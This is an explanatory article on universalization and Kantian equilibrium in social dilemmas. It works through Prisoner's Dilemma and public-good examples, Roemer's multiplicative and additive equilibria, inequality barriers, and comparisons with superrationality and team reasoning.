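# Kantian equilibrium and universalization reasoning in multi-agent cooperation

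## Social dilemmas and the question "What if everyone did that?"

Universalization is a way of choosing or judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did it, or felt free to do it. The idea is familiar from moral philosophy, especially Immanuel Kant's, and from everyday arguments about voting and recycling. Economists have turned it into mathematical theories of cooperation, psychologists have tested it as an account of moral judgment, and computer scientists have begun to build it into AI agents. Most of this work concerns social dilemmas, situations in which people who each act sensibly in their own interest produce a result that all of them would have preferred to avoid. Researchers describe these dilemmas using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another.

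### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which a person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. It can stand for money, fish or anything else the player cares about.

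The standard prediction for a game is its Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own action. John Nash introduced it in a one-page article in 1950. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) explains it with an "announcement test", which a set of choices passes if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced their choices at the same moment. If advice to a group fails this test, at least one member would do better to ignore it while the others follow it. Each player takes everyone else's action as fixed and looks for the best reply to it. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) describes this as treating the other players as inert.

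An outcome can pass the announcement test and still be bad for everyone. Economists compare outcomes by a separate standard, Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. This is a weak requirement that ignores fairness, since an outcome in which one player takes everything can meet it. But an outcome that fails it is wasteful, because at least one player could have been better off without anyone else being worse off.

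### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tests learning algorithms on a version with the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

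If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. The lopsided outcomes are efficient because any move away from them leaves the defector worse off. The players could not both improve on mutual cooperation by each randomizing between the two actions, because the 3 that each gets from mutual cooperation exceeds 2.5, the average of the 5 and the 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that in some other games of this shape, both players do better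 by randomizing.

The prisoner's dilemma dates from January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a version of it one hundred times to see whether people would settle on the equilibrium. Players in that experiment, and in many since, often cooperated at least part of the time. Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, pointed out that one hundred rounds against the same partner make a different game from a single round, so cooperation in the long game did not show that defecting in the short one was irrational. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

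### A game of contributions

Many dilemmas turn on how much to do, where the Prisoner's Dilemma offers only a yes or a no. Imagine two players who each choose a contribution to some shared project, x1 for player 1 and x2 for player 2. Every unit that either of them contributes is worth 1 to both. Contributing costs the contributor half the square of the amount, so that the first unit costs 0.5, the second a further 1.5 and the third a further 2.5. Player 1 therefore earns

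x1 + x2 − x1²/2,

and player 2 earns the same sum less x2²/2.

A player who takes the other's contribution as given compares the benefit of giving slightly more with its cost. The benefit per unit is always 1, and the cost per unit at a contribution of x is x (the derivative of x²/2), so the player gains by giving more until x reaches 1. This calculation doesn't depend on the other player's choice, so contributing 1 is a dominant action, and the Nash equilibrium is for both to contribute 1. Each then earns 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

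If both players give the same amount x, each earns 2x − x²/2. When both give slightly more, each gains 2 per extra unit, because the partner's contribution rises too, while the marginal cost is still x. The best common contribution is therefore 2, which gives each player a payoff of 4 − 2 = 2. No other pair of contributions gives a larger total, so the outcome is Pareto-efficient. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies the general form of this game, in which each unit is worth b to both players and the marginal cost rises with the contribution. A Nash player contributes until the marginal cost equals b, while the best common contribution is where it equals 2b.

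The better outcome is fragile because a player can gain by giving less. If player 1 gives 1 instead of 2 while player 2 still gives 2, player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 and player 2's falls to 1. The table shows what a player earns from each choice.

| Own contribution | Other gives 2 | Other gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 2.5 | 1.5 |

These four payoffs are ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The loss grows quickly with group size. If ten players contribute on the same terms, with each unit worth 1 to every player, a player who considers only their own contribution still gives 1, and everyone earns 9.5. If everyone gave 10, the best common contribution, each would earn 50.

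Both games are symmetric, meaning that all players have the same actions and a player's payoff does not depend on who they are. For example, whoever defects alone gets 5. Symmetry makes the question "what if we both did this?" easy to pose, because "the same action" has an obvious meaning and both players rank the common actions in the same order. It is much less clear what acting alike would mean for a fisher with a trawler and a fisher with a rowing boat, who might change their catches by the same tonnage or by the same percentage. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) argues that the scale on which everyone's action changes is part of the decision problem, and that two reasonable scales may lead to different outcomes.

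### Giving too little and taking too much

The contribution game is a small model of a public good. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, classifies goods by how hard it is to exclude people from benefiting and by how much one person's use leaves for others. With a public good, such as national defence or a weather forecast, exclusion is hard and one person's benefit takes little from anyone else's. Exclusion is equally hard with a common-pool resource, for which Ostrom's examples are fisheries, forests and groundwater, but what one user takes is no longer available to others.

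Under the usual assumptions, Nash players contribute too little to a public good and take too much from a common pool. Garrett Hardin gave the second problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, in a 1968 article about herdsmen on an open pasture. Each herdsman keeps all the income from any cow he adds but shares the damage to the grass with the others, so each keeps adding cows.

Hardin's pasture also shows that anyone asking "what if everyone did that?" must describe "that" carefully. The pasture would be ruined if every herdsman grazed without limit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if none grazed, the grass would be pristine and useless. The best common amount of grazing lies somewhere in between, so the herdsmen need to compare amounts, as the players of the contribution game do with giving.

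### Kant's formula and its everyday relative

Kant's formula of universal law, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires people to act only on a maxim that they can also will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* divides the test into four steps. The person states the maxim, imagines a world in which everyone follows it as a law of nature, asks whether such a world is conceivable, and then asks whether they could rationally will to act on the maxim in it. Borrowing money on a promise one means to break fails the third step, because if everyone did this, nobody would take anyone's word and promises could not exist.

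*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) starts with the puzzle of why so many people think it is wrong not to vote, even though one vote almost certainly won't change a national election and staying home is legal and common. When asked why, people eventually give some version of "imagine if everybody did that". They say the same about picking flowers in a public park. Taken literally, this reasoning would make it wrong to become a dentist, because a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues therefore interpret the question as "What if everyone *felt free* to do that?" Most people don't want to be dentists, so there is no harm in everyone feeling free to become one.

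Kant's test is whether one can conceive and will the universal law without contradiction, whereas the everyday question is about how well or badly things would go. The economists' versions are closer to the everyday question, and philosophers disagree about how far they count as Kantian.

### Where the question can enter

In both games, asking "What if everyone did that?" identifies the better outcome. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 3 rather than 1, and if everyone contributes 2, each gets 2 rather than 1.5. But the answer alone does not motivate anyone to act on it, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. Theories of universalization differ in where they place the question, and researchers have tried at least four places.

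*A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2017) places universalization in how agents optimize. Players keep ordinary self-interested preferences but ask, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who reasons this way compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and ignores the outcomes in which only one player defects. This gives an alternative to Nash equilibrium called simple Kantian equilibrium, which raises the mathematical questions of when it exists and when it is efficient. The account does not rely on altruism, since two people may build a house together because each wants a roof, even if neither cares whether the other has shelter.

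Roemer offers this as an alternative to the usual explanation of cooperation, in which players who meet repeatedly punish those who defect. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so others must be ready to punish those who fail to punish. If the players know which round is the last, the threat of punishment fails in that round and then, by backward reasoning, in every earlier one. Fear of punishment also doesn't explain why people recycle when nobody is watching. Roemer's alternative requires players to trust that the others will reason as they do. In a true one-off encounter, where players have no grounds for that trust, Roemer concedes that the Nash equilibrium is the rational solution.

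In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) make universalization part of an agent's preferences. The agent cares partly about the payoff it actually gets and partly about the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way. Agents with these preferences then play an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Because the weight on the second payoff can vary, an agent can be slightly moral or entirely so. Preferences can also be inherited, so Alger and Weibull can ask which degree of morality would survive natural selection.

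Roemer rejects the general strategy of explaining cooperation by adding moral motives to preferences. He remarks that someone who teaches a daughter the quadratic formula may feel a warm glow when she understands it, but did not teach her to get the glow. In symmetric games, though, an agent who gives the moral motive full weight looks for the same common action as Roemer's cooperator. At that extreme, the two could not be told apart by their behaviour in such games, and the disagreement is about why people cooperate.

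People can also ask "What if everyone did that?" when they are judging a situation in which they have no stake. Levine and colleagues describe a fishery where a powerful new hook goes on sale. One person who uses it catches more fish and harms nobody, but if many use it, the fish die out. The actual effects of one person's use give no reason to object to it, but universalization does if enough other people would like to use the hook. The resulting theory is about how people make moral judgments, and it can be tested by checking whether those judgments change with the number of others who are interested. It does not cover what the same people would do if they had the hook themselves.

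The last place is the design of the agents themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that AI agents increasingly negotiate, trade and draw on shared resources with one another, and that some of them run the same source code. A designer who supplies every agent can make them all reason alike, which a human player can only hope for. In their algorithm, Kant-Q, each agent learns only from the rounds in which all agents happened to take the same action, so it compares only common actions. A designer wants to know whether such learning converges, how long it takes and what happens when an outsider joins. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes a constant defector.

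## Kantian equilibrium: definitions, proofs and unequal players

Economists first studied universalization as a remedy for the shortage of public goods. *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics* (Laffont, 1975), subtitled an introduction to Kantian economics, models identical people who each assume that everyone else will contribute as much as they do. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, explains that these people supply the efficient amount of the public good, even without a suitable tax. Because they are identical, they all contribute the same amount and benefit equally.

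John Roemer came to the idea by a different route, through work with Joaquim Silvestre on whether an economy could divide its output in proportion to work and still be Pareto-efficient. In 1993 they proved that such divisions exist under general conditions. By 1996 Roemer had noticed that, under these divisions, no worker would want everyone's hours to change by the same percentage. He called this a Kantian equilibrium and developed it in a 2010 article, a 2015 survey and a 2019 book. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2018) remarks that the simplest version, for players in identical positions, took another twenty years to think of.

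Roemer (2012), in *Kantian optimization*, sorts theories of cooperation by what people care about and how they look for their best action. Behavioural economists usually change only what people care about, by adding a concern for others or a taste for fairness, while Roemer changes only how they look for their best action. A Kantian player asks what would happen if everyone changed their actions together but still judges the result by their own payoff, so Kantian reasoning doesn't require imagining oneself in another person's position.

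### The best common action

A simple Kantian equilibrium is the action each player would most like all players to take. If V_i stands for player i's payoff, it is an action x* such that, for every player i and every available action x,

V_i(x*, x*, …, x*) ≥ V_i(x, x, …, x).

All players must agree on x*. They do in a symmetric game, because a common action gives everyone the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma x* is cooperation, and in the contribution game it is a contribution of 2.

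Whether this action is efficient depends on how players affect one another. Roemer calls a game strictly monotone increasing if a player always gains when someone else's action rises, as with contributions to a public good, and strictly monotone decreasing if the player always loses, as with fishing on a shared lake. In either case, any simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto-efficient.

The proof for contributions is by contradiction. Suppose a rival set of contributions is better than everyone giving x* for at least one player and worse for none. The rival contributions cannot all be equal, because x* is already every player's favourite common action. Let m be the largest of them. If everyone gave m, a player who already gives m would be strictly better off than under the rival set, because some of the others would give more and the player's own cost would stay the same. This player likes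 the rival set at least as much as everyone giving x*, and so prefers m to x* as a common action, which contradicts the definition of x*.

In the contribution game, for example, one player might give 3 and the other 1. The player who gives 3 earns 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. If both gave 3, that player would earn 1.5, which is less than the 2 from both giving 2. The same argument works for a shared lake, with the player who fishes least. The players need not be identical, as long as they have the same favourite common action.

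The proof requires the game to be monotone. In the "battle of the sexes", which Roemer also examines, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each can insist on their own favourite or give way. If both insist, each attends their favourite event alone. If both give way, each attends the other's favourite alone, which is worse. The best common action is therefore to insist, but both would be happier if one insisted and the other gave way. The game is not monotone, because a partner who gives way makes someone who insists better off and someone who also gives way worse off.

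### Scaling and shifting

Now suppose each unit contributed is worth 4 to player 2 and still 1 to player 1. Player 1 earns x1 + x2 − x1²/2 as before, and player 2 earns 4(x1 + x2) − x2²/2. Player 1 would like both to give 2, while player 2 would like both to give 8. No common action is best for both players, so the game has no simple Kantian equilibrium.

Roemer's solution is to universalize changes in place of actions. A fisher who is thinking of fishing 10% longer considers whether she would like everyone to fish 10% longer. A hunter who would like a two-hour nap considers how things would go if the whole party took one. These questions lead to two definitions:

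- A multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is a set of actions that no player would want to see everyone scale by the same factor. For every player i, V_i(rx1, …, rxn) is largest at r = 1.
- An additive Kantian equilibrium is a set of actions that no player would want to see everyone shift by the same amount. For every player i, V_i(x1 + r, …, xn + r) is largest at r = 0.

In a symmetric game, a simple Kantian equilibrium passes both tests. With unequal players, the tests usually pick out different actions. If payoffs are smooth and concave (each further step in a given direction helps less or hurts more), a condition on derivatives identifies each equilibrium with positive actions. Writing V_ij for the effect on player i's payoff of a small rise in player j's action, the conditions for every player i are

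Nash: V_ii = 0

Multiplicative: x1·V_i1 + … + xn·V_in = 0

Additive: V_i1 + … + V_in = 0.

A Nash player considers only how their own action affects their payoff, whereas a Kantian player adds up the effects of everyone's actions on that payoff. The multiplicative version weights each effect by the size of the action, since a 1% change is larger for someone who already does a lot.

In the contribution game, let b stand for what a unit is worth to a player, which is 1 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. A Nash player gives b, so the contributions are 1 and 4. If everyone scales by r, a player earns b·r(x1 + x2) − r²x²/2, where x is that player's own contribution. Setting the derivative to zero at r = 1 gives

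x² = b(x1 + x2).

The square of player 2's contribution is therefore four times the square of player 1's, so player 2 gives twice as much. Substituting x2 = 2·x1 into player 1's condition gives x1² = 3·x1, so player 1 gives 3 and player 2 gives 6. In the additive version, if both players give one more unit, each gains 2b at a marginal cost of x. Setting these equal gives x = 2b, so player 1 gives 2 and player 2 gives 8.

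| Equilibrium | Contributions (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 1, 4 | 4.5 | 12 |
| **Multiplicative** | 3, 6 | 4.5 | 18 |
| **Additive** | 2, 8 | 8 | 8 |

A small change to the earlier proof shows that both Kantian outcomes are Pareto-efficient. For the multiplicative version, we pick the player whose contribution in the rival set is the largest multiple of their equilibrium contribution, and suppose everyone scales up by that multiple. For the additive version, we pick the player whose contribution has risen the most in absolute terms. The multiplicative proof divides by the equilibrium contributions, so it works only if they are all positive.

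### Who gains from cooperating

Efficiency does not guarantee that everyone gains. In the table, player 1 earns no more at the multiplicative equilibrium than at Nash, and player 2 earns a third less at the additive equilibrium than at Nash.

A value of 4 turns out to be the borderline for player 1. If a unit is worth v to player 2, the Nash contributions are 1 and v, which gives player 1 a payoff of v + 1/2. The multiplicative contributions are 1 + √v and v + √v, and player 1 earns (1 + √v)²/2. The change in player 1's payoff is therefore

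(1 + √v)²/2 − (v + 1/2) = √v − v/2,

which is positive below v = 4, zero at 4 and negative above it. At v = 9, for example, player 1's payoff falls from 9.5 to 8. The total contribution rises from 10 to 16, which is worth 6 to player 1. But player 1 now gives 4 instead of 1, and that costs an extra 7.5. At Nash, player 1 was already enjoying the large contribution that player 2 made for selfish reasons.

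The additive equilibrium pays both players 2v, so player 1 gains relative to Nash, but player 2 loses when v is above 2. When v is above 4, each version leaves one of the players worse off than at Nash. Whenever v is above 1, player 1 prefers the additive version and player 2 the multiplicative one, so two people who have resolved to universalize and trust each other to do so can still disagree about what to do.

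### Could altruism give the same result?

The unequal game also bears on Roemer's claim that a change of preferences cannot replace a change of reasoning. It can in a symmetric game, where two Nash players who both care about the sum of their payoffs choose the best common action. In the unequal game, players who maximize the sum would each give 5. The total would be 25, the largest possible, but player 1 would earn −2.5 and player 2 would earn 27.5. Player 1 does not take a loss in either Kantian equilibrium. Roemer argues that to reproduce the multiplicative equilibrium with altered preferences, a theorist would have to know the equilibrium first and then adjust the preferences to fit.

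In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) disputes the distinction between preferences and ways of optimizing. Economists infer preferences from choices, so two people who choose differently in the same situation have different preferences by definition. Salonia proves that in games with two players and two actions, a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium between players whose preferences rank actions by what would happen if the other player changed their action in the same proportion.

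Roemer and Salonia disagree less than they seem to, because Roemer's argument works against preferences about outcomes, such as a wish for a larger total, while Salonia uses preferences about actions that have Roemer's question "what if everyone changed like this?" built into them. The remaining disagreement matters mainly for judging welfare. Roemer measures a Kantian player's welfare by their material payoff, and Salonia doubts that this is legitimate for someone who also cares about how they act.

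### Ways of sharing a catch

Roemer's strongest results concern people who produce something together and divide it. Suppose fishers share a lake, and their total catch G(E) depends on their total hours E, with diminishing returns. Each keeps their own catch, so someone who works a tenth of the hours gets about a tenth of the fish. A Nash fisher works too long, because some of the fish caught in an extra hour would otherwise have gone to others.

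If everyone's hours rise by 1%, however, the shares stay the same. A fisher who works e hours catches (e/E)·G(rE) when everyone scales by r. At r = 1 this grows at the rate e·G′(E), while the fisher's own hours grow at the rate e. The extra catch per extra hour is therefore G′(E), so multiplicative Kantian fishers weigh their time against what one more hour adds to the total catch. The earlier proof showed only that, when people keep their own catch, no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Here, that holds even if the fish can be redistributed.

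When hunters divide everything equally, the additive version achieves the same result. If all n hunters work r more hours, each receives G(E + nr)/n, which again grows at the rate G′(E). Roemer proves that keeping one's catch is the only sharing rule under which multiplicative reasoning always achieves this stronger kind of efficiency.

Between these two rules lies a continuous family. Each member of it gives person i the share

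(e_i + β)/(E + nβ),

as if everyone had worked β extra hours. When β is zero, shares are proportional to work, and as β grows they approach equality. If two people work 6 and 2 hours and β is 4, they receive 10/16 and 6/16 of the output, halfway between a proportional and an equal split. The matching Kantian question is whether a person would like to scale everyone's hours, counting the extra β. Roemer shows that if shares may depend only on hours worked, these are the only rules that any form of Kantian reasoning can implement efficiently in every economy of this type. Nash reasoning does worse, since no sharing rule makes it efficient in all such economies with a finite number of people.

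Roemer takes this as support for the theory, because proportional and equal division are the two classical ideas of fair sharing. But the theorem requires efficiency in every economy of the type, so other rules may work well in a particular one. A community also cannot decide in advance to distribute half its output by work and half equally, because the proportion that a given β produces depends on total hours, which are known only once people have reached the equilibrium. Roemer concedes that multiplicative reasoning assumes that a fisher with a faster boat is entitled to the advantage it brings.

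Roemer's model of market socialism also uses the additive calculation. In the model, the state taxes income at a rate t and returns the revenue in equal shares. A worker who works an extra day at a wage w keeps (1 − t)w after tax. A Nash worker in a large economy counts only this amount, because the share of their own tax that they get back is negligible. An additive Kantian worker considers what would happen if everyone worked an extra day. Each would then also get back tw, for a total gain of the full wage w. Additive Kantian workers would therefore not work less because of the tax, and voters could redistribute as much as they liked without losing efficiency. The result requires a whole workforce to reason this way, which is a much stronger assumption than agreement among the fishers on one lake.

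### Reaching any efficient outcome

In the unequal contribution game, neither version made both players better off than at Nash, but some other efficient outcomes would. A pair of positive contributions is efficient exactly when (x1 − 1)(x2 − 4) = 4 and both factors are positive. If the players give 7/3 and 7, for example, they earn about 6.6 and 12.8, compared with 4.5 and 12 at Nash.

*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) proves that multiplicative reasoning can reach any such outcome if the players first accept suitable minimum contributions and then scale only what they give above the minimum. The theorem assumes that payoffs are concave, that others' actions always help or always hurt, and that everyone's action is positive in the chosen outcome.

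At an efficient point, a small joint change in some direction neither helps nor hurts either player. The point is a multiplicative equilibrium if the line in that direction passes through zero contributions, because scaling moves both players along that line. Sloev and Lianos keep the efficient point but measure each player's contribution from a minimum instead of from zero. At the additive outcome (2, 8), the direction is one unit from each player. If the minimums are 1 and 7, each player gives exactly 1 above the minimum, so scaling these amounts changes both contributions equally. The additive outcome therefore becomes a multiplicative equilibrium. Minimums of 5/6 and 5 do the same for contributions of 7/3 and 7.

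For a designer, this makes Kantian reasoning compatible with any view of fairness, whether the aim is the largest total or the best deal for the worst-off. But it also makes the theory less useful for prediction. If the right minimums can support any efficient outcome, we can predict little about who will bear the burden from knowing that people are Kantian. Sloev and Lianos leave open how the players would agree on the minimums, and calculating them requires knowing everyone's payoffs.

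### Three barriers when incomes differ

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, examine what happens when people have to agree to cooperate. In their model, two people with the same tastes but different incomes each divide their income between a public good and private consumption. Each person's payoff is ln B + ln c, where B is the total amount of the public good and c is that person's own consumption. Sloev and Lianos assume that the two can commit to whatever they agree on, so cheating is not a problem.

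The first barrier is the one player 1 met in the contribution game. If the two scale their contributions, each gives half their income. This leaves the poorer person better off than at Nash only if the richer person's income is less than 5/4 of the poorer person's. When inequality is just above this threshold, a small gift from the richer person can make cooperation acceptable to the poorer one. The gift doesn't change either person's Nash payoff as long as both contribute at Nash, because those payoffs then depend only on the sum of the incomes.

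The second barrier is disagreement about what to scale. The two people could equally well apply the multiplicative test to private consumption, because people contribute whatever they do not consume. Scaling contributions universalizes sacrifice, while scaling consumption universalizes the standard of living. If they scale consumption, equal consumption passes the test as long as the poorer person can afford it. The poorer person prefers that outcome, while the richer person prefers to scale contributions.

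The third barrier is that equal consumption is only one of many outcomes that satisfy both people's conditions. The two conditions reduce to the same equation, which requires total consumption to be half of total income. The equation does not determine how to divide that consumption, so the two people still have to bargain.

An example from Grillo illustrates the conflict with incomes of 1 and 3 and the payoff B × c, which ranks outcomes in the same order as ln B + ln c.

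| Outcome | Contributions (poorer, richer) | Poorer earns | Richer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| **Scaling contributions** | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Equal consumption** | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Equal gains over Nash** | 0.1875, 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

Sloev and Lianos state that the richer person always prefers equal consumption to the Nash outcome, but in this example equal consumption lowers that person's payoff from 2.25 to 2. Their formulas imply that the richer person loses whenever the larger income is more than about 2.4 times the smaller. Above that ratio, each person would have a reason to refuse the version the other prefers.

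The last row is Grillo's alternative. Grillo argues that cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part, and therefore counts two people's actions as alike when together they give both the same gain over Nash. Each person then looks for the largest equal gain, and both arrive at the same outcome. However, equal gains are meaningful only if different people's payoffs are comparable. Multiplying one person's payoffs by ten would not change their preferences, but it would change which outcome counts as equal. Roemer's versions compare actions, which are often easier to measure. Grillo also shows that other fixed proportions would work just as well, and acknowledges that agreeing on a target already takes some coordination.

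### Existence, multiple answers and what players must know

Roemer and Silvestre's theorem guarantees a multiplicative equilibrium for fishers under very general conditions. Roemer's later existence results are narrower. He proves that an additive equilibrium exists for people who share output equally if their preferences are strictly concave and working more does not make them value consumption more. His proof for the rules in between assumes that an extra unit of output is always worth the same to a person.

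The multiplicative test can also allow too many equilibria. If nobody contributes, multiplying all contributions by any factor still gives zero, so nobody can prefer a different factor. Zero contributions therefore always pass the test, as Roemer and Salonia both note. In the contribution game, this equilibrium leaves both players with a payoff of zero. Roemer's efficiency theorem covers only positive actions for this reason. The additive test rules out this outcome because both players would prefer that everyone give more.

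Zero contributions can cause confusion in the additive version too. In the game with incomes of 1 and 3, contributions of 0 and 2 meet Roemer's definition of an additive equilibrium, because adding r to both would give each person (2 + 2r)(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0. Grillo, however, reports that this game has no additive equilibrium.

Checking an equilibrium takes little information. In the contribution game, a player needs to know only their own value, their own contribution and the total. Finding one is harder. In one natural procedure, each player works out the change they would like everyone to make, then makes that change themselves. In the additive version, this takes the players from the Nash contributions to (2, 8) in a single step. Roemer proves that the procedure also converges for two people who share output equally, if an extra unit of output is always worth the same to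 them.

In the multiplicative version of the same game, players who start from (1, 4) never reach the equilibrium at (3, 6). Player 1 would like everyone to give five times as much, and player 2 would like everyone to give 1.25 times as much, so both end up giving 5. Player 1 then wants to scale down and player 2 wants to scale up, which takes them to (2, 8). The next step returns them to (5, 5), and the cycle repeats for ever. Nash equilibrium has a similar weakness, since economists have no general account of how players arrive at one.

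Roemer's view of how realistic the multiplicative and additive versions are has varied. The 2018 paper describes simple Kantian reasoning as natural and the other two versions as unnatural, and presents those two as advice that a fishing community might choose to follow. In *How we cooperate*, Roemer is more hopeful and suggests that people who trust one another, such as delegates to a climate conference or representatives of national trade unions, could learn them.

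A planner could calculate the equilibrium, but would need to know everyone's preferences, and people may have reason to misstate them. In the contribution game, suppose a planner asks both players what a unit is worth to them and then assigns the multiplicative contributions. If player 2 reports 3 instead of the true value of 4, and player 1 answers truthfully, the planner assigns about 2.7 to player 1 and 4.7 to player 2. Player 2's payoff then rises from 18 to about 18.7, and player 1's falls from 4.5 to about 3.7.

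## Superrationality and team reasoning compared with Kantian optimization

Superrationality and team reasoning often pick out the same action as simple Kantian equilibrium. Superrationality holds that players who know they reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?" and then does their part. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) describes all three theories as reaching the same mathematical definition from different starting points. A superrational player relies on a belief about how others think, a team reasoner on membership of a group, and Roemer's Kantian player on a norm about how to choose. These differences affect what players do when they doubt one another or when the best plan would give them different roles.

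### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, invited twenty friends to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Each friend gave one answer, which was played against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs from the first section in dollars. The friends could not consult one another. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter (1985) reports in *Metamagical Themas* that fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15.

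Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate, because valid reasoning should convince every rational person. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without any contact. If the Prisoner's Dilemma also has one rational choice, every rational player will make it, so the players only need to compare $57 with $19. They can rely on this comparison only if they expect the others to make it too, and expect the others to expect it of them, and so on. Hofstadter calls players in this position superrational. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had made a shorter version of the argument in the 1960s. Because the game looks the same to both players, the rational choice must be the same for both, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two matching outcomes.

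Hardly any of the friends reasoned this way. One defected after a sleepless night, unable to see how one person's choice could affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for showing the advantages of cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once. Among the cooperators, one had tossed a coin and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. Hofstadter concluded that even the cooperators had acted for the wrong reasons.

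### Hi-Lo and the idea of a team

The case for team reasoning starts with Hi-Lo, a game that most people find trivial. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, since a player who expects the other to choose low does best by choosing low too. A player should choose high if the other will do so with probability greater than 1/3. But the other player faces the same problem, and the standard assumptions don't determine what either should expect. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that the choice of high can't be validly derived from these assumptions, although the great majority of people in experiments choose it.

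All three views rule out both players choosing low. A Kantian player compares the payoff of 2 when both choose high with the payoff of 1 when both choose low. A superrational player makes the same comparison, confident that the other will reach the same answer. A team reasoner considers all four combinations and finds that high with high is best. Gold and Colman (2018) argue that the main attraction of team reasoning is that it explains why it is rational to choose the outcome that is best for everyone.

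Altruism does not solve the problem. The two players always receive equal payoffs, so caring about the other person or about inequality does not change how they rank the outcomes. Gold and Sugden find the same difficulty in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 8, mutual defection pays 6, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players care only about their average payoff, they value mutual cooperation at 8, mutual defection at 6 and unilateral defection at 5. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium because neither player can raise the average by switching alone. Altruists in symmetric games can therefore reach the best common action, but they can also settle on a worse one.

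Gold and Sugden present team reasoning as an argument that each member of a group can follow. The member reasons that everyone in the group thinks of it as a single agent and wants to achieve its objective, that one combination of actions achieves it best, and that she should therefore do her part of that combination. The premises about the group must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in Hofstadter's letter, mutual cooperation gives the group its highest average payoff, so each member cooperates.

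An individual in the same game can argue for defecting as validly as a team can argue for cooperating. Gold and Sugden reply that the two arguments do not contradict each other, because one is about what "I" should do and the other is about what "we" should do. Nobody, they argue, can act as a separate individual and as part of a team at the same time. The theory of team reasoning does not specify which of the two a person should act as. Some philosophers think rationality or morality requires people to join the team. Margaret Gilbert's work suggests that people form a team by publicly committing themselves.

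### Uncertain partners

The economist Michael Bacharach thought that something in the situation, rather than a choice, prompts people to see a game as a problem for "us", much as one drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo normally prompts the thought of "us". The Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may notice the chance of being double-crossed instead of the shared interest.

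In Bacharach's model, as Gold and Sugden set it out, each player independently adopts the "we" frame with probability ω and otherwise defects. A player who does adopt it looks for the best plan for everyone who adopts it, allowing for the chance that the partner hasn't. If the plan is to cooperate, each player cooperates with probability ω. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, where the lopsided outcomes average 2.5, the average payoff is then

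3ω² + 2.5·2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)² = 1 + 3ω − ω².

This plan beats every other whenever ω is above zero. A team reasoner should therefore cooperate even when the partner will almost certainly defect, because a lone cooperator raises the average payoff from 1 to 2.5, although that player gets nothing.

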